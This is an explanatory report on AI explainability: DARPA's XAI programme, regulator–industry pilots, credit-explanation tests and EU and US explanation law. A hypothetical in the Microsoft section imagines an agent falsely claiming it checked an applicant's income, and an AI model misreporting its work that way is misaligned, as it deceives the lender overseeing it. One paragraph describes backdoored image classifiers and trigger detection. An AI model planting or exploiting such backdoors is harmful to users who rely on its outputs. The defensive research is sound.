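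This is a strong design, but the evaluation was less independent than the Naval Research Laboratory's title suggests. In the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problems and ran its own experiments, using the laboratory's framework as a template. For the remaining 30 months, DARPA had planned to give all the teams common problems and to test existing techniques on the same problems. By 2019, Gunning and Aha were writing that the developers and the evaluator would select the problems. Turek's briefing of July 2021 (Turek, in *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*) doesn't rank the teams or the three strategies.

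The psychology team's task seems to have shrunk as well. DARPA had wanted a computational model that could predict, before any user testing, how well an explanation would work. In Gunning and Aha's schedule this became a "theoretical model", although DARPA still promised a computational one in its March 2019 budget document. A reliable predictor would have been useful because without one, each new kind of explanation needs its own study.

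### What the user studies found

Turek counts 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 of them took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. Studies with online workers can show whether an ordinary person understands an explanation, but they are weaker evidence about intelligence analysts and drone operators, who know the subject and have more to lose from a mistake.

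In one study that did use specialists, researchers from Rutgers and GE Healthcare gave radiologists chest images together with an algorithm's finding on pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around the lung. To explain each finding, the software selected images the algorithm had learned from, some with the condition and some without. It chose them using Bayesian teaching, which looks for the few examples most likely to lead a learner to the model's conclusion. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm better than they could predict the condition.

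This suggests that the radiologists had learned something about the algorithm itself. Suppose a radiologist is right about 80 per cent of images and the algorithm about 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. If she assumed that the algorithm always agreed with her, she would predict it correctly only 74 per cent of the time (72 per cent when both are right, plus 2 per cent when both are wrong). To do better than 80 per cent, she would need to know where the algorithm differs from her. But if the same blurry images mislead both, her predictions could be right up to 90 per cent of the time without any explanation. A comparison group of radiologists who saw no examples would settle the question, but Turek doesn't mention one. He also doesn't say how many radiologists there were or how large the difference was. An earlier Rutgers experiment with unfamiliar images offers some support, since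 Gunning and Aha report that explanations made people's reasoning about a model more accurate.

Carnegie Mellon worked on poisoned image classifiers, a problem with a definite right answer. An attacker who poisons a classifier gives it a backdoor, so that a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, makes it mislabel a picture. The university's tool generates altered images that hint at what the trigger might be. A person looks through them, picks out a suspicious patch, and tests whether adding it to other pictures changes their labels. As of September 2020, people with the tool did better than automated detectors. We can't tell from this comparison how much the tool contributed and how much the person did, because the automated detectors had no human help. The task is close to the backdoor contest that IFP's plan would allow.

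The same work also showed that users could set off the fault without the attacker's exact trigger, so people other than the attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

Researchers at Berkeley let people give advice to a self-driving car as well as receive explanations from it. The advice consisted of written rules, which could supply knowledge of the road that the car's training had missed. According to Turek, this raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone and made the car drive more safely. The safety finding matters more because the programme aimed to increase trust only where it was warranted, and safer driving is at least a reason to think it was.

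Turek's general lessons from the user studies are more cautious than the programme's original aims. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, but this shows only that they were more satisfied, which could be true even if the explanations were useless. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for the user to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse. What the studies measured could change over time, so a single session may be a poor guide to how people will use a system after a month.

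These lessons are fairly consistent. Reading an explanation is worth the time when the system is wrong, because the explanation may show the user why, but it changes nothing when the system is right and the case is easy. Users don't know in advance which case they are in, so they must either read every explanation or guess which ones to skip. Later experiments on human reliance examined whether reading explanations helps people catch more errors.

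### The trade-off between accuracy and explainability

In its call, DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate. The agency wanted a range of techniques so that developers could choose their own balance. Gunning and Aha graphed the trade-off, but they called the graph notional, and the methods' positions on it were not measurements. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has since argued against the assumption that accuracy and explainability must be traded off.

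The best evidence in Turek's briefing comes from Guided Zoom, a Berkeley technique for telling apart very similar things, such as two variants of an aircraft. The network first generates some likely labels. An algorithm originally designed for explanation then finds the parts of the picture that support each label. It compares these with the evidence the network used for that label in training. If the two don't match well, the system can change its answer.

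| Images | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy with Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

On the bird images, this removes about 15 per cent of the errors, so explanation methods can make a system more accurate. But the results barely test DARPA's claim that readable models predict less well than unreadable ones, because the network inside Guided Zoom is as unreadable as it was before. Testing that claim would require running both kinds of model on the same data, for example the Dallas team's logic models and a deep network on the same cooking videos. The common problems in DARPA's plan would have suited this comparison. Turek's briefing, five years after the call, still shows the trade-off as a notional graph.

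### What outlived the programme

The teams' final deliverable was a software library for building explainable systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's page on the programme, describes it as a set of modules that others could refine for defence or commercial use. The toolkit has a public website, XAITK. The measures in the table above may be just as useful, since researchers can apply them to any kind of explanation, including kinds that didn't exist in 2017.

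DARPA also started a programme called Assured Autonomy, which it described in 2018 as "an outgrowth" of XAI. Its researchers use mathematical proof and tests in simulation to look for guarantees that a learning system will stay within safe limits. Users do not necessarily need to understand the system. In fiscal year 2019 the programme received $17.5 million, nearly as much as XAI. DARPA was therefore funding both explanation and assurance several years before critics of interpretability called for a change in priorities. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still following XAI after it ended, and its *XAI* (2022) listed Turek as the programme's lead.

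In his 2021 briefing, Turek also considered how to evaluate decisions that XAI's measures could not handle. Task performance is easy to score when there is a right answer, but there may not be one when, for example, every option will do serious harm. He proposed measuring how closely an AI system's choices align with those of a group of trusted human decision-makers. This would show whether the system decides as experienced people do, though it would not explain why.

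XAI ended before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. Its teams worked with text, including news and social media posts, but their systems typically produced a label, a short answer about a picture or a move in a game. A researcher can ask a participant to predict such an output and then check the prediction. But a language model can phrase the same advice in thousands of ways, so the researcher must first decide which differences between the prediction and the output matter. Task performance is also harder to define when one model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions for the same user.

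The source of the explanation has changed too. Raytheon BBN's system built its sentence about the bicycle from neurons that were active when the network answered, so researchers could at least check the sentence against those neurons. When a chatbot explains its own answer in writing, the explanation doesn't come with a record of the computation to check it against.

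## What have regulators and companies tried together?

The programmes that regulators and companies have run together mostly used existing explanation methods, whereas DARPA paid for new ones. These joint programmes have produced guidance, reports and software more often than evidence about whether the explanations are correct.

| Programme | Who ran it | Dates | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project ExplAIn | UK data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute | 2018–2020 | Guidance |
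| AI Public-Private Forum | Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority | 2020–2022 | Report on practice in finance |
| Veritas | Monetary Authority of Singapore and financial firms | 2019–2023 | Assessment methods and software |
| AI Verify | A Singapore government agency, then a foundation with company members | From 2022 | Testing software |
| Confiance.ai | French research institutes and manufacturers | 2021–2024 | Engineering methods and software |
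| Explainable Machine Learning Challenge | FICO, Google and several universities | 2018 | Competing models on public data |
| FinRegLab study | FinRegLab, Stanford researchers and seven technology companies | Results in 2022 and 2023 | Test results |
| AI Transparency Initiative | Microsoft and more than 40 organisations | From November 2026 | Planned standards |

### Project ExplAIn

In 2018 the British government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write practical guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. The two organisations first sought views from citizens' juries and industry roundtables, as the ICO's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters* describes.

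A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who spend several days questioning experts and then report their conclusions. According to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects, the ICO and a health research centre in Greater Manchester wanted to know how people would weigh an AI system's accuracy against its ability to show how it reached a decision. Two juries of 18 people, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, met for five days each in early 2019. They considered systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and choosing which offenders to send on a rehabilitation programme. In the two medical cases, most jurors preferred accuracy to an explanation. They gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice, where an explanation might help someone challenge the decision or do better next time.

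This is a good reason to vary explanations by setting, but weak evidence that patients can do without them. The question assumed that the more accurate system would be harder to explain, a trade-off that DARPA drew on a graph but never measured. The ICO also acknowledged that the juries had heard a lot about the systems' accuracy and little about their limits, which may have made explanations seem less useful. The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that worked on the juries, quotes a Coventry juror who felt "like quite an expert" by the end. The jurors had by then learned far more than most people who receive an explanation will know.

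The ICO published its *Project explAIn Interim report* in June 2019. According to Wired-Gov's *ICO launch explainable AI interim report*, the report's strongest message was that context is key, because people's reasons for wanting an explanation depend on the decision. The final guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, followed in May 2020 and distinguishes six types of explanation.

| Type | What it covers | For the refused applicant |
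|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | Two missed payments and a modest income |
| Responsibility | Who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review | The lender's credit team and its contact details |
| Data | What data went into the decision | The payment record and where it came from |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias | A comparison of refusal rates by age |
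| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | How often the score predicts repayment correctly |
| Impact | How the decision affects people | What the refusal means for later applications |

Only the rationale explanation has to account for what the model computed. A lender with an uninterpretable neural network could provide the other five explanations and still be unable to give the applicant a faithful reason, although the guidance tells organisations to think hard before choosing such a model. The other five are still useful, because an applicant who wants to dispute a record of a missed payment needs to know where it came from and whom to contact, and even a perfect feature attribution would not provide that.

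It is hard to know how widely organisations use the guidance, because it isn't a statutory code and nobody has to report whether they follow it. The interim report had already identified cost and the pace of innovation as obstacles, according to Khub's *Project ExplAIn Interim Report*, a summary on a website for public servants.

### The AI Public-Private Forum

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority set up their forum in October 2020. About twenty people from banks, insurers, technology companies and universities discussed data, model risk and governance at four quarterly meetings and in workshops between meetings. Explainability came up mainly under model risk. In the final report of February 2022, the members argued that firms should consider what they tell customers as well as the model's internals.

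The forum let regulators hear how firms were using AI before deciding whether to write new rules. It did not test any explanations, so the regulators had to rely on members' accounts of their own practice. The two regulators then published a discussion paper in October 2022 and, a year later, a summary of the responses that contained no policy proposals. They evidently found the format useful, because they have since set up another group, the AI Consortium.

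### Software from Singapore and France

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial AI in 2018. The next year it started Veritas, a consortium to turn those principles into checks that a bank could carry out. Veritas began with fairness in credit scoring and marketing, published methods for all four principles in 2022, and released a second version of its open-source software in June 2023. By then, 31 companies had joined. Member firms tried the methods on their own models, and the consortium published case studies. The case studies show that the methods can work inside a bank, but they are mostly self-assessments.

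Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority introduced AI Verify, a testing framework for any industry, in 2022. In June 2023 it made AI Verify open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose members include Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. The software runs technical tests for fairness, robustness and explainability, and companies answer questions about their procedures for matters that software can't test, such as human oversight. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark. For explainability, the software calculates which inputs most affected the model's outputs, but it doesn't assess whether the resulting explanation is good.

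In 2025, the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. This was closer to independent testing and suggests there is demand for it. But the pilot covered generative AI applications in general and did not focus mainly on explanations.

France's Confiance.ai program had a budget of about €45 million for 2021 to 2024. The research institute SystemX led the program, with Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and Valeo among the industrial partners. The partners wanted to build AI into products and factories where a fault could injure people or stop production. One of their test cases was a Renault system that inspects welds, where an engineer has to know whether the system's result is based on the weld or on a reflection beside it. Explainability was one topic among several, along with robustness and data quality, so the budget isn't comparable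 with the roughly $73 million that DARPA planned for its XAI program over four years. The partners produced a method for engineering trustworthy systems and a large collection of software components, many of them public.

### The FICO challenge

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, an experiment, took about a year, which was less time than the programmes based on meetings. Project ExplAIn needed about two years to produce its guidance, and the forum's report came 16 months after its launch. Tests with published results are still rarer than guidance, probably because of incentives rather than the time they take. A company that sells an explanation tool has little to gain from a public finding that the tool does no better than chance.

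FICO, the company behind the credit scores that most US lenders use, organised an AI explainability challenge with Google and academics from universities including Berkeley, Oxford and MIT. FICO released anonymised records of about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each record contained 23 inputs, such as the number of late payments and the length of the credit history. Entrants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, using a model whose workings people could not follow, and then explain that model.

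A team from Duke University that included Cynthia Rudin departed from the plan and entered an inherently interpretable model. It did so because the best neural networks were at most about one percentage point more accurate than much simpler methods on these data, as Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin recounted in 2019 in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*. That gap was smaller than the difference the random choice of test cases could make.

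Their model sorts the inputs into ten families, such as late payments or recent applications for credit. A small formula gives each family a risk between 0 and 1, and a second formula weights the ten risks and adds them up. Suppose an applicant has a risk of 0.8 for late payments, with a weight of 2, and a risk of 0.3 for recent applications, with a weight of 1. Late payments then contribute 1.6 to the total and recent applications 0.3. An explanation that lists these contributions is faithful by construction, because the model uses the same numbers. The applicant can also see which entries raised the late-payments risk.

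The judges gave first prize to a team from IBM Research, whose entry was also readable because it was a few short rules. Duke had built an interactive display for exploring its model, but the organisers decided after the deadline that judges would not see such displays. FICO ran its own evaluation and gave Duke a separate award. The two best-known entries therefore both used readable models, although the contest was about explaining unreadable ones.

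This result applies to well-prepared data. One of the 23 inputs was a summary estimate of the applicant's risk, which helps a simple model considerably. The competition measured how well the models predicted repayment and what judges thought of the explanations, but it didn't test whether applicants or loan officers understood the explanations.

### FinRegLab's tests

FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test tools that explain opaque credit models. They published results in April 2022 and an update in July 2023. Blattner, Stark and colleagues knew of no other public, independent evaluation of such tools in the context of US lending rules (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, 2023). Seven technology companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI.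 The funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth. Regulators attended advisory meetings as observers, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023).

The researchers hid which results belonged to which vendor and changed the labels from one part of the paper to the next. This probably made it easier to recruit vendors, but it also prevents lenders from using the study to choose a product.

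The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012, with 652 inputs for each. The researchers trained two simple models on 44 of the inputs and two complex ones on all 652. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The simple regression scored 0.820, and the best complex model, which combined many decision trees, scored 0.871.

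Complexity therefore improved accuracy here, unlike in the FICO challenge. But one company built a model on only 20 inputs, using a method intended to be easier to interpret. Since every company's model scored at least 0.844, this one must have closed at least almost half the gap.

For the main task, the researchers took 3,000 applicants whose default risk the tree model put above 10 per cent and treated them as refused. Each tool had to identify the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal, which is about the number of reasons in an adverse action notice. US lenders must give this notice when they refuse credit or worsen its terms. Five companies submitted answers, and the researchers added four sets from open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

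Nobody knew the right answers, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model accepts that person, the four inputs can't be the whole reason for the refusal. In the lender's example, if the lender named only the two missed payments, the test would find someone with two missed payments but average income and tenure, who scores 405 and gets the loan. In the second test, the researchers changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour where they could and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs.

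| How the tool chose inputs (complex models) | Similar applicants whom the model accepted | Average change in predicted default risk | Refusals that became acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk (4 sets) | 4% | −4 percentage points | 13% |
| LIME (3 sets) | 28% | +1 percentage point | 3% |
| Random choice | 33% | 0 | 2% |

The four SHAP sets in the table did well. Even with randomly chosen inputs, two-thirds of the similar applicants were refused, so the baseline for the 4 per cent is 33 per cent. LIME did little better than random choice, and changes that should have helped applicants often raised their predicted risk. The tools differed much less on the simple models. A vendor's demonstration of a tool on a small model may therefore give very little evidence of how it will perform on a large one.

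Two other sets also used SHAP but did worse, because they ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of whether they helped or hurt the applicant. Under the lender's formula, an applicant with an income of 45, three missed payments and 15 years in the job scores 375, which is 120 points below average. Missed payments lower the score by 150 points and income lowers it by 20, while tenure raises it by 50. Ranked by size alone, tenure comes second, so a letter giving two reasons would wrongly list long tenure as a reason for the low score. In the study, the worse of these two sets had similar applicants accepted in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the worst of the four sets in the table. This one software setting made more difference than the choice between a commercial product and a free one.

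The tools that passed the tests still sometimes identified different inputs for the same person. Most of these disagreements disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late, but both belong in a group for late mortgage payments. The Duke team had built such groups into its model from the start.

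These tests can show that one tool is better than another, or better than chance, but not that the four inputs were the most important ones, as Blattner and colleagues acknowledge. It would have helped to include a model with a known formula, like the lender's, so that anyone could calculate the right answer. The study also did not extend to the letter that an applicant receives. The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so the companies could not translate the four inputs into reasons in plain language. Unlike XAI's researchers, FinRegLab did not test explanations on people, but it did check them against the model, which XAI's researchers had seldom done.

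### Using the explanations

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to identify a realistic way for each refused applicant to be accepted within a year, which US law doesn't require. This is a counterfactual explanation limited to changes the applicant could plausibly make. Nobody can shorten a credit history, for example, and few people clear all their debts in twelve months. Some companies took the inputs with the highest SHAP values and adjusted them by trial and error until the model accepted the applicant. One company looked for a group of accepted applicants whom the refused person could most easily come to resemble. Two used algorithms that search directly for the fewest and smallest changes needed for acceptance.

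On the complex models, these routes often failed unless they included many changes or unrealistically large ones, because each of the hundreds of inputs has only a small effect. Inputs also tend to change together, and the tools had little information about how. Paying off a credit card usually improves several related inputs at once, which makes the calculation too pessimistic. But someone who pays it off with a personal loan may gain almost nothing. To give sound advice, a lender would need to know what happens when people change their behaviour, and a model that only predicts default doesn't contain that information.

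Explanations were even less useful for reducing discrimination. Lenders have traditionally looked for the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups and removed them. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper on this part of the study, reports that removing those inputs did not make the models significantly fairer and made them considerably less accurate. This is probably because the remaining inputs carry much of the same information. If a lender dropped years in the job because it disadvantaged young applicants, the length of their credit history would still reveal their age.

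Automated searches did much better, and the 2023 update reports the same pattern. The researchers built one method that trains a model to be accurate while penalising it for the gap between groups. By varying the penalty, they produced a range of models from which a lender could choose. The method doesn't require an explanation of any individual decision. This is good evidence for testing outcomes directly where a lender can measure the outcome it cares about, but such testing doesn't give refused applicants the reasons they still need.

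FinRegLab found that no single tool was best at every task. A general certificate of explainability therefore seems unwise, because a tool that is good at finding reasons for a refusal may be poor at showing why a model's behaviour changes from year to year.

### Microsoft's AI Transparency Initiative

The newest programme concerns AI agents, which are systems that use software and data to carry out tasks without a person approving each step. Microsoft (2026) announced the AI Transparency Initiative on 17 November and named Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars among more than 40 participants. Microsoft says they will help write open standards meant to make AI systems safe, accountable and checkable by outsiders, whichever company made the model. It also promised to take a larger part in NIST's work on standards for agents and to build the results into its own products. The announcement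 sets no deadline or budget and doesn't require participants to adopt the standards.

Microsoft wants organisations to be able to monitor which data their AI systems access and what they do with it, check this without relying on the systems' own accounts, and set limits on what the systems may do. These aims concern the systems' conduct, though Microsoft's description of the problem sounds like a call for explainability. The company argues that organisations often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and an outcome, and that existing controls don't show what happens inside the models. Its head of security, Hayete Gallot, wants "greater transparency into the model itself". Only one participant in the announcement, KPMG's security chief, mentions explainability, in a list of things that trust requires.

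According to *微软联合埃森哲、Adobe、万事达卡、沃尔沃等 40 多家组织推进 AI 标准*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, an organisation should know what instructions and permissions an agent received, which model it ran on, which data and tools it used, and what it did. It should then check the agent's own account against records from separate systems, such as those that manage identity and access. After an incident, the same records should help investigators work out what happened.

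These are mostly records of actions. Suppose a lender uses an agent to process applications. The records could show that the agent opened an applicant's payment history, ran the scoring model, received a score of 355 and sent a refusal. If the agent claimed to have checked the applicant's income with an employer, the lender could find out whether it had contacted one. This would expose some false explanations that the lender would miss by taking the agent's word. But if the agent had read the whole file and refused the applicant on its own judgement, the records would show which pages it had opened, but not which of them had led to the refusal.

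## When does the law require an explanation, and of what?

The European Union and the United States require explanations for only some AI decisions. Each duty applies after a particular event, such as a refusal of credit, and entitles particular people to particular information. The applicant with a score of 355 could therefore receive quite different letters, depending on where the lender operates and whether a loan officer took part in the decision.

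| Duty | Trigger | Who receives the information | Content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (EU) | A decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | The person concerned, on request | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision; complaint, court action, compensation |
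| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Supply of a high-risk AI system | The organisation that uses the system | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret outputs | Authorities can order correction or withdrawal |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Supply of a high-risk AI system | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand, override and stop it | Authorities can order correction or withdrawal |
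| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | An adverse decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Refusal or worsening of credit, by any method | The applicant | Specific principal reasons | Damages; action by regulators |
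| Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed | An adverse decision in which high-risk AI was a substantial factor | The consumer | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, data and sources | Correction and appeal; action by the attorney general |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. Under Article 22, a company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about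 the logic involved", which the company must normally supply within a month of a request.

The word "solely" seems to let lenders avoid the rule by having a loan officer approve each refusal with a click. The EU's highest court narrowed one version of this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, in the wording that the law firm Michalsons quotes.

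The duty therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender, as the privacy lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. This is sensible, because a lender that buys a score usually cannot explain it. But the court did not define how strongly the lender must rely on the score. A lender whose officers overrule the score once in a thousand cases surely draws strongly on it, while one whose officers overrule it in a third of cases might not.

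In the refused-loan example, the lender calculates its own score, so there is no third party. If the computer sends the refusal by itself, Article 22 applies. If an officer reads the file and could decide either way, it probably doesn't. In an intermediate case, an officer approves every refusal without opening the file, and it would be odd if that approval removed the applicant's rights.

SCHUFA did not settle how much a company must disclose about the logic of its decision, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The court had a chance to settle this in an Austrian dispute over a phone contract.

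### A refusal over ten euros a month

A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it supplied a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it considered that the company had already complied, although the company had told CK nothing more.

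CK went to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which appointed an expert. The expert thought she should receive at least the data behind each factor, the formula, the value she was given for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also thought the company should list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, to allow checking. The Vienna court then asked the EU's court how much of this the GDPR required.

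In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK could require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Some language versions of the regulation call for useful or relevant information and others for important information, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. The explanation must also be concise, easily accessible and intelligible. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from giving an explanation.

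The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The letter that gave the loan applicant's debts as the reason for refusal would fail, even if the debts would have justified a refusal. ISO/IEC's draft would have counted such a justification as an explanation, but the ruling does not, at least when a company presents it as the logic of an automated decision.

### Why the formula is not enough

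The court reasoned that people need the information to use their right to give their view and contest the decision, and they can hardly contest reasons they don't understand. A company therefore doesn't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex mathematical formula, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The lender's formula alone would not tell the applicant that the lender had recorded two missed payments or that the pass mark was 400, even though the formula fits on one line and a lender might argue that it is not complex. An adequate letter might read: "Our computer used your income of 40, two missed payments and three years in your job. It refused the loan because your score was 355 and we require 400. Compared with our average applicant, the missed payments lowered your score most." This letter is much more useful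 than the formula for contesting the decision.

The court also suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, known as a counterfactual explanation. For example, the lender could write that the application would have succeeded with one missed payment instead of two. Unlike the routes to acceptance that FinRegLab tested, the change does not have to be one the applicant can still make, because the statement is meant to explain the decision, not to advise on the next application.

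Counterfactuals suit this duty in that a lender using a neural network can check them by changing the input and running the network again, even if it cannot interpret the weights. But a single counterfactual only partly explains the "principles" applied. The applicant would learn that missed payments mattered but not that income and job tenure did too. The court said only that the Vienna judges could find counterfactual information sufficiently transparent and intelligible, so a cautious lender would also list the inputs and their effects.

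### Checking the explanation

CK had good reason to doubt what she had been told, since the score she received contradicted the refusal. The court said she could use the general right of access in Article 15 to verify her personal data, including the profile the company had created. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable one she received, the company also had to explain the difference as part of the logic involved.

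Access to the data may be the more valuable right for the loan applicant, who could then get a wrongly recorded missed payment corrected without disputing the weights.

It is harder to check whether a company has described its model truthfully. The Vienna judges had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the recipient can verify it. The court did not adopt that test or endorse the expert's list. CK is entitled to a true explanation, but she may need a regulator or judge to establish that it is true.

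### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already disclosed. Austrian law supported this argument, because it generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. Trade secrets deserve protection, but they cannot justify refusing all information, and the balance between secrecy and access depends on the individual case.

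A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides whether the applicant receives all, part or none of it. The company therefore cannot decide the matter alone, and competitors do not automatically gain access to its formula.

The conflict arises even with short explanations. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that the score was 355, that the pass mark is 400 and that an income of 51.25 would have been just enough to pass. The applicant can divide the 45-point gap by the additional 11.25 of income and find that income has a weight of 4. Similar statements about the other two inputs would reveal the rest of the formula. A judge could protect the formula by withholding the exact thresholds and still let the lender name the missed payments and say how one fewer would have affected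 the result.

One letter would reveal far less about a large neural network, but disclosing the network privately to a judge would also solve less of the problem. The judge would receive millions of weights that neither side could interpret. To test the company's explanation, someone would have to run the model on altered applications, so access to a working copy may matter more than access to the formula.

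### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The ruling answered a question that legal scholars had argued over since before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people had only a limited right to be informed. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision after it is made, and in their view the binding text required only the first.

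They based their case partly on where the word "explanation" appears. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps judges interpret the law but creates no rights by itself. Article 22 lists human intervention and the right to contest but not explanation, and legislators had dropped a draft that would have included it. Wachter and her colleagues also noted that Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase, "logic involved", to describe information that companies must give when they collect data, before any decision exists. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, they reasoned, it cannot refer to the reasons for a particular decision.

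Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps a person without technical training to exercise legal rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also thought that explaining the system could not, in practice, be separated from explaining the decision. For example, anyone who knows how the lender's score works and what the applicant's three inputs were can work out exactly why the score was 355.

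In its 2025 ruling, the court agreed with Selbst and Powles on the main point, finding a "genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h) that covers both the decision-making mechanism and its result for the person concerned. It used the recital to interpret the article, so it did not need the recital to be binding. The argument from purpose is also more persuasive, because a right to contest a decision would be little use to an applicant who knew only how the lender treated people in general.

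Wachter and her colleagues were still right about some of the limits. The ruling concerns decisions under Article 22, so it does not establish the same right where a person makes the decision with real discretion. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell also anticipated part of the remedy when they proposed using counterfactuals to explain a decision without revealing the model's inner workings. The court left national judges to decide how detailed an explanation must be.

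### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Annex III of the act lists systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. The act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If an analyst at the lender chose the three weights by hand, the score may not meet this definition, although the GDPR would still apply. The lender might instead have bought a model that a vendor had trained on past loans.

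Article 13 requires the vendor to make the model transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor's instructions must cover the model's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. If the model deducts more points for missed payments when an applicant's income is low, as in the altered version of the loan formula, the lender's staff would need to know this to read an attribution correctly. The applicant is not entitled to the instructions.

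Article 14, on human oversight, requires the vendor to supply the system so that the lender's overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output too readily. For the officer who sees "355, refuse", this means at least knowing what the score covers and having a way to overrule it. Experiments on overseers matter because a vendor can meet this design duty and still sell to a lender whose officers never overrule a score.

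The applicant's own right to an explanation is in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even when a human makes the decision, so it covers many of the cases that the GDPR leaves out by referring to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

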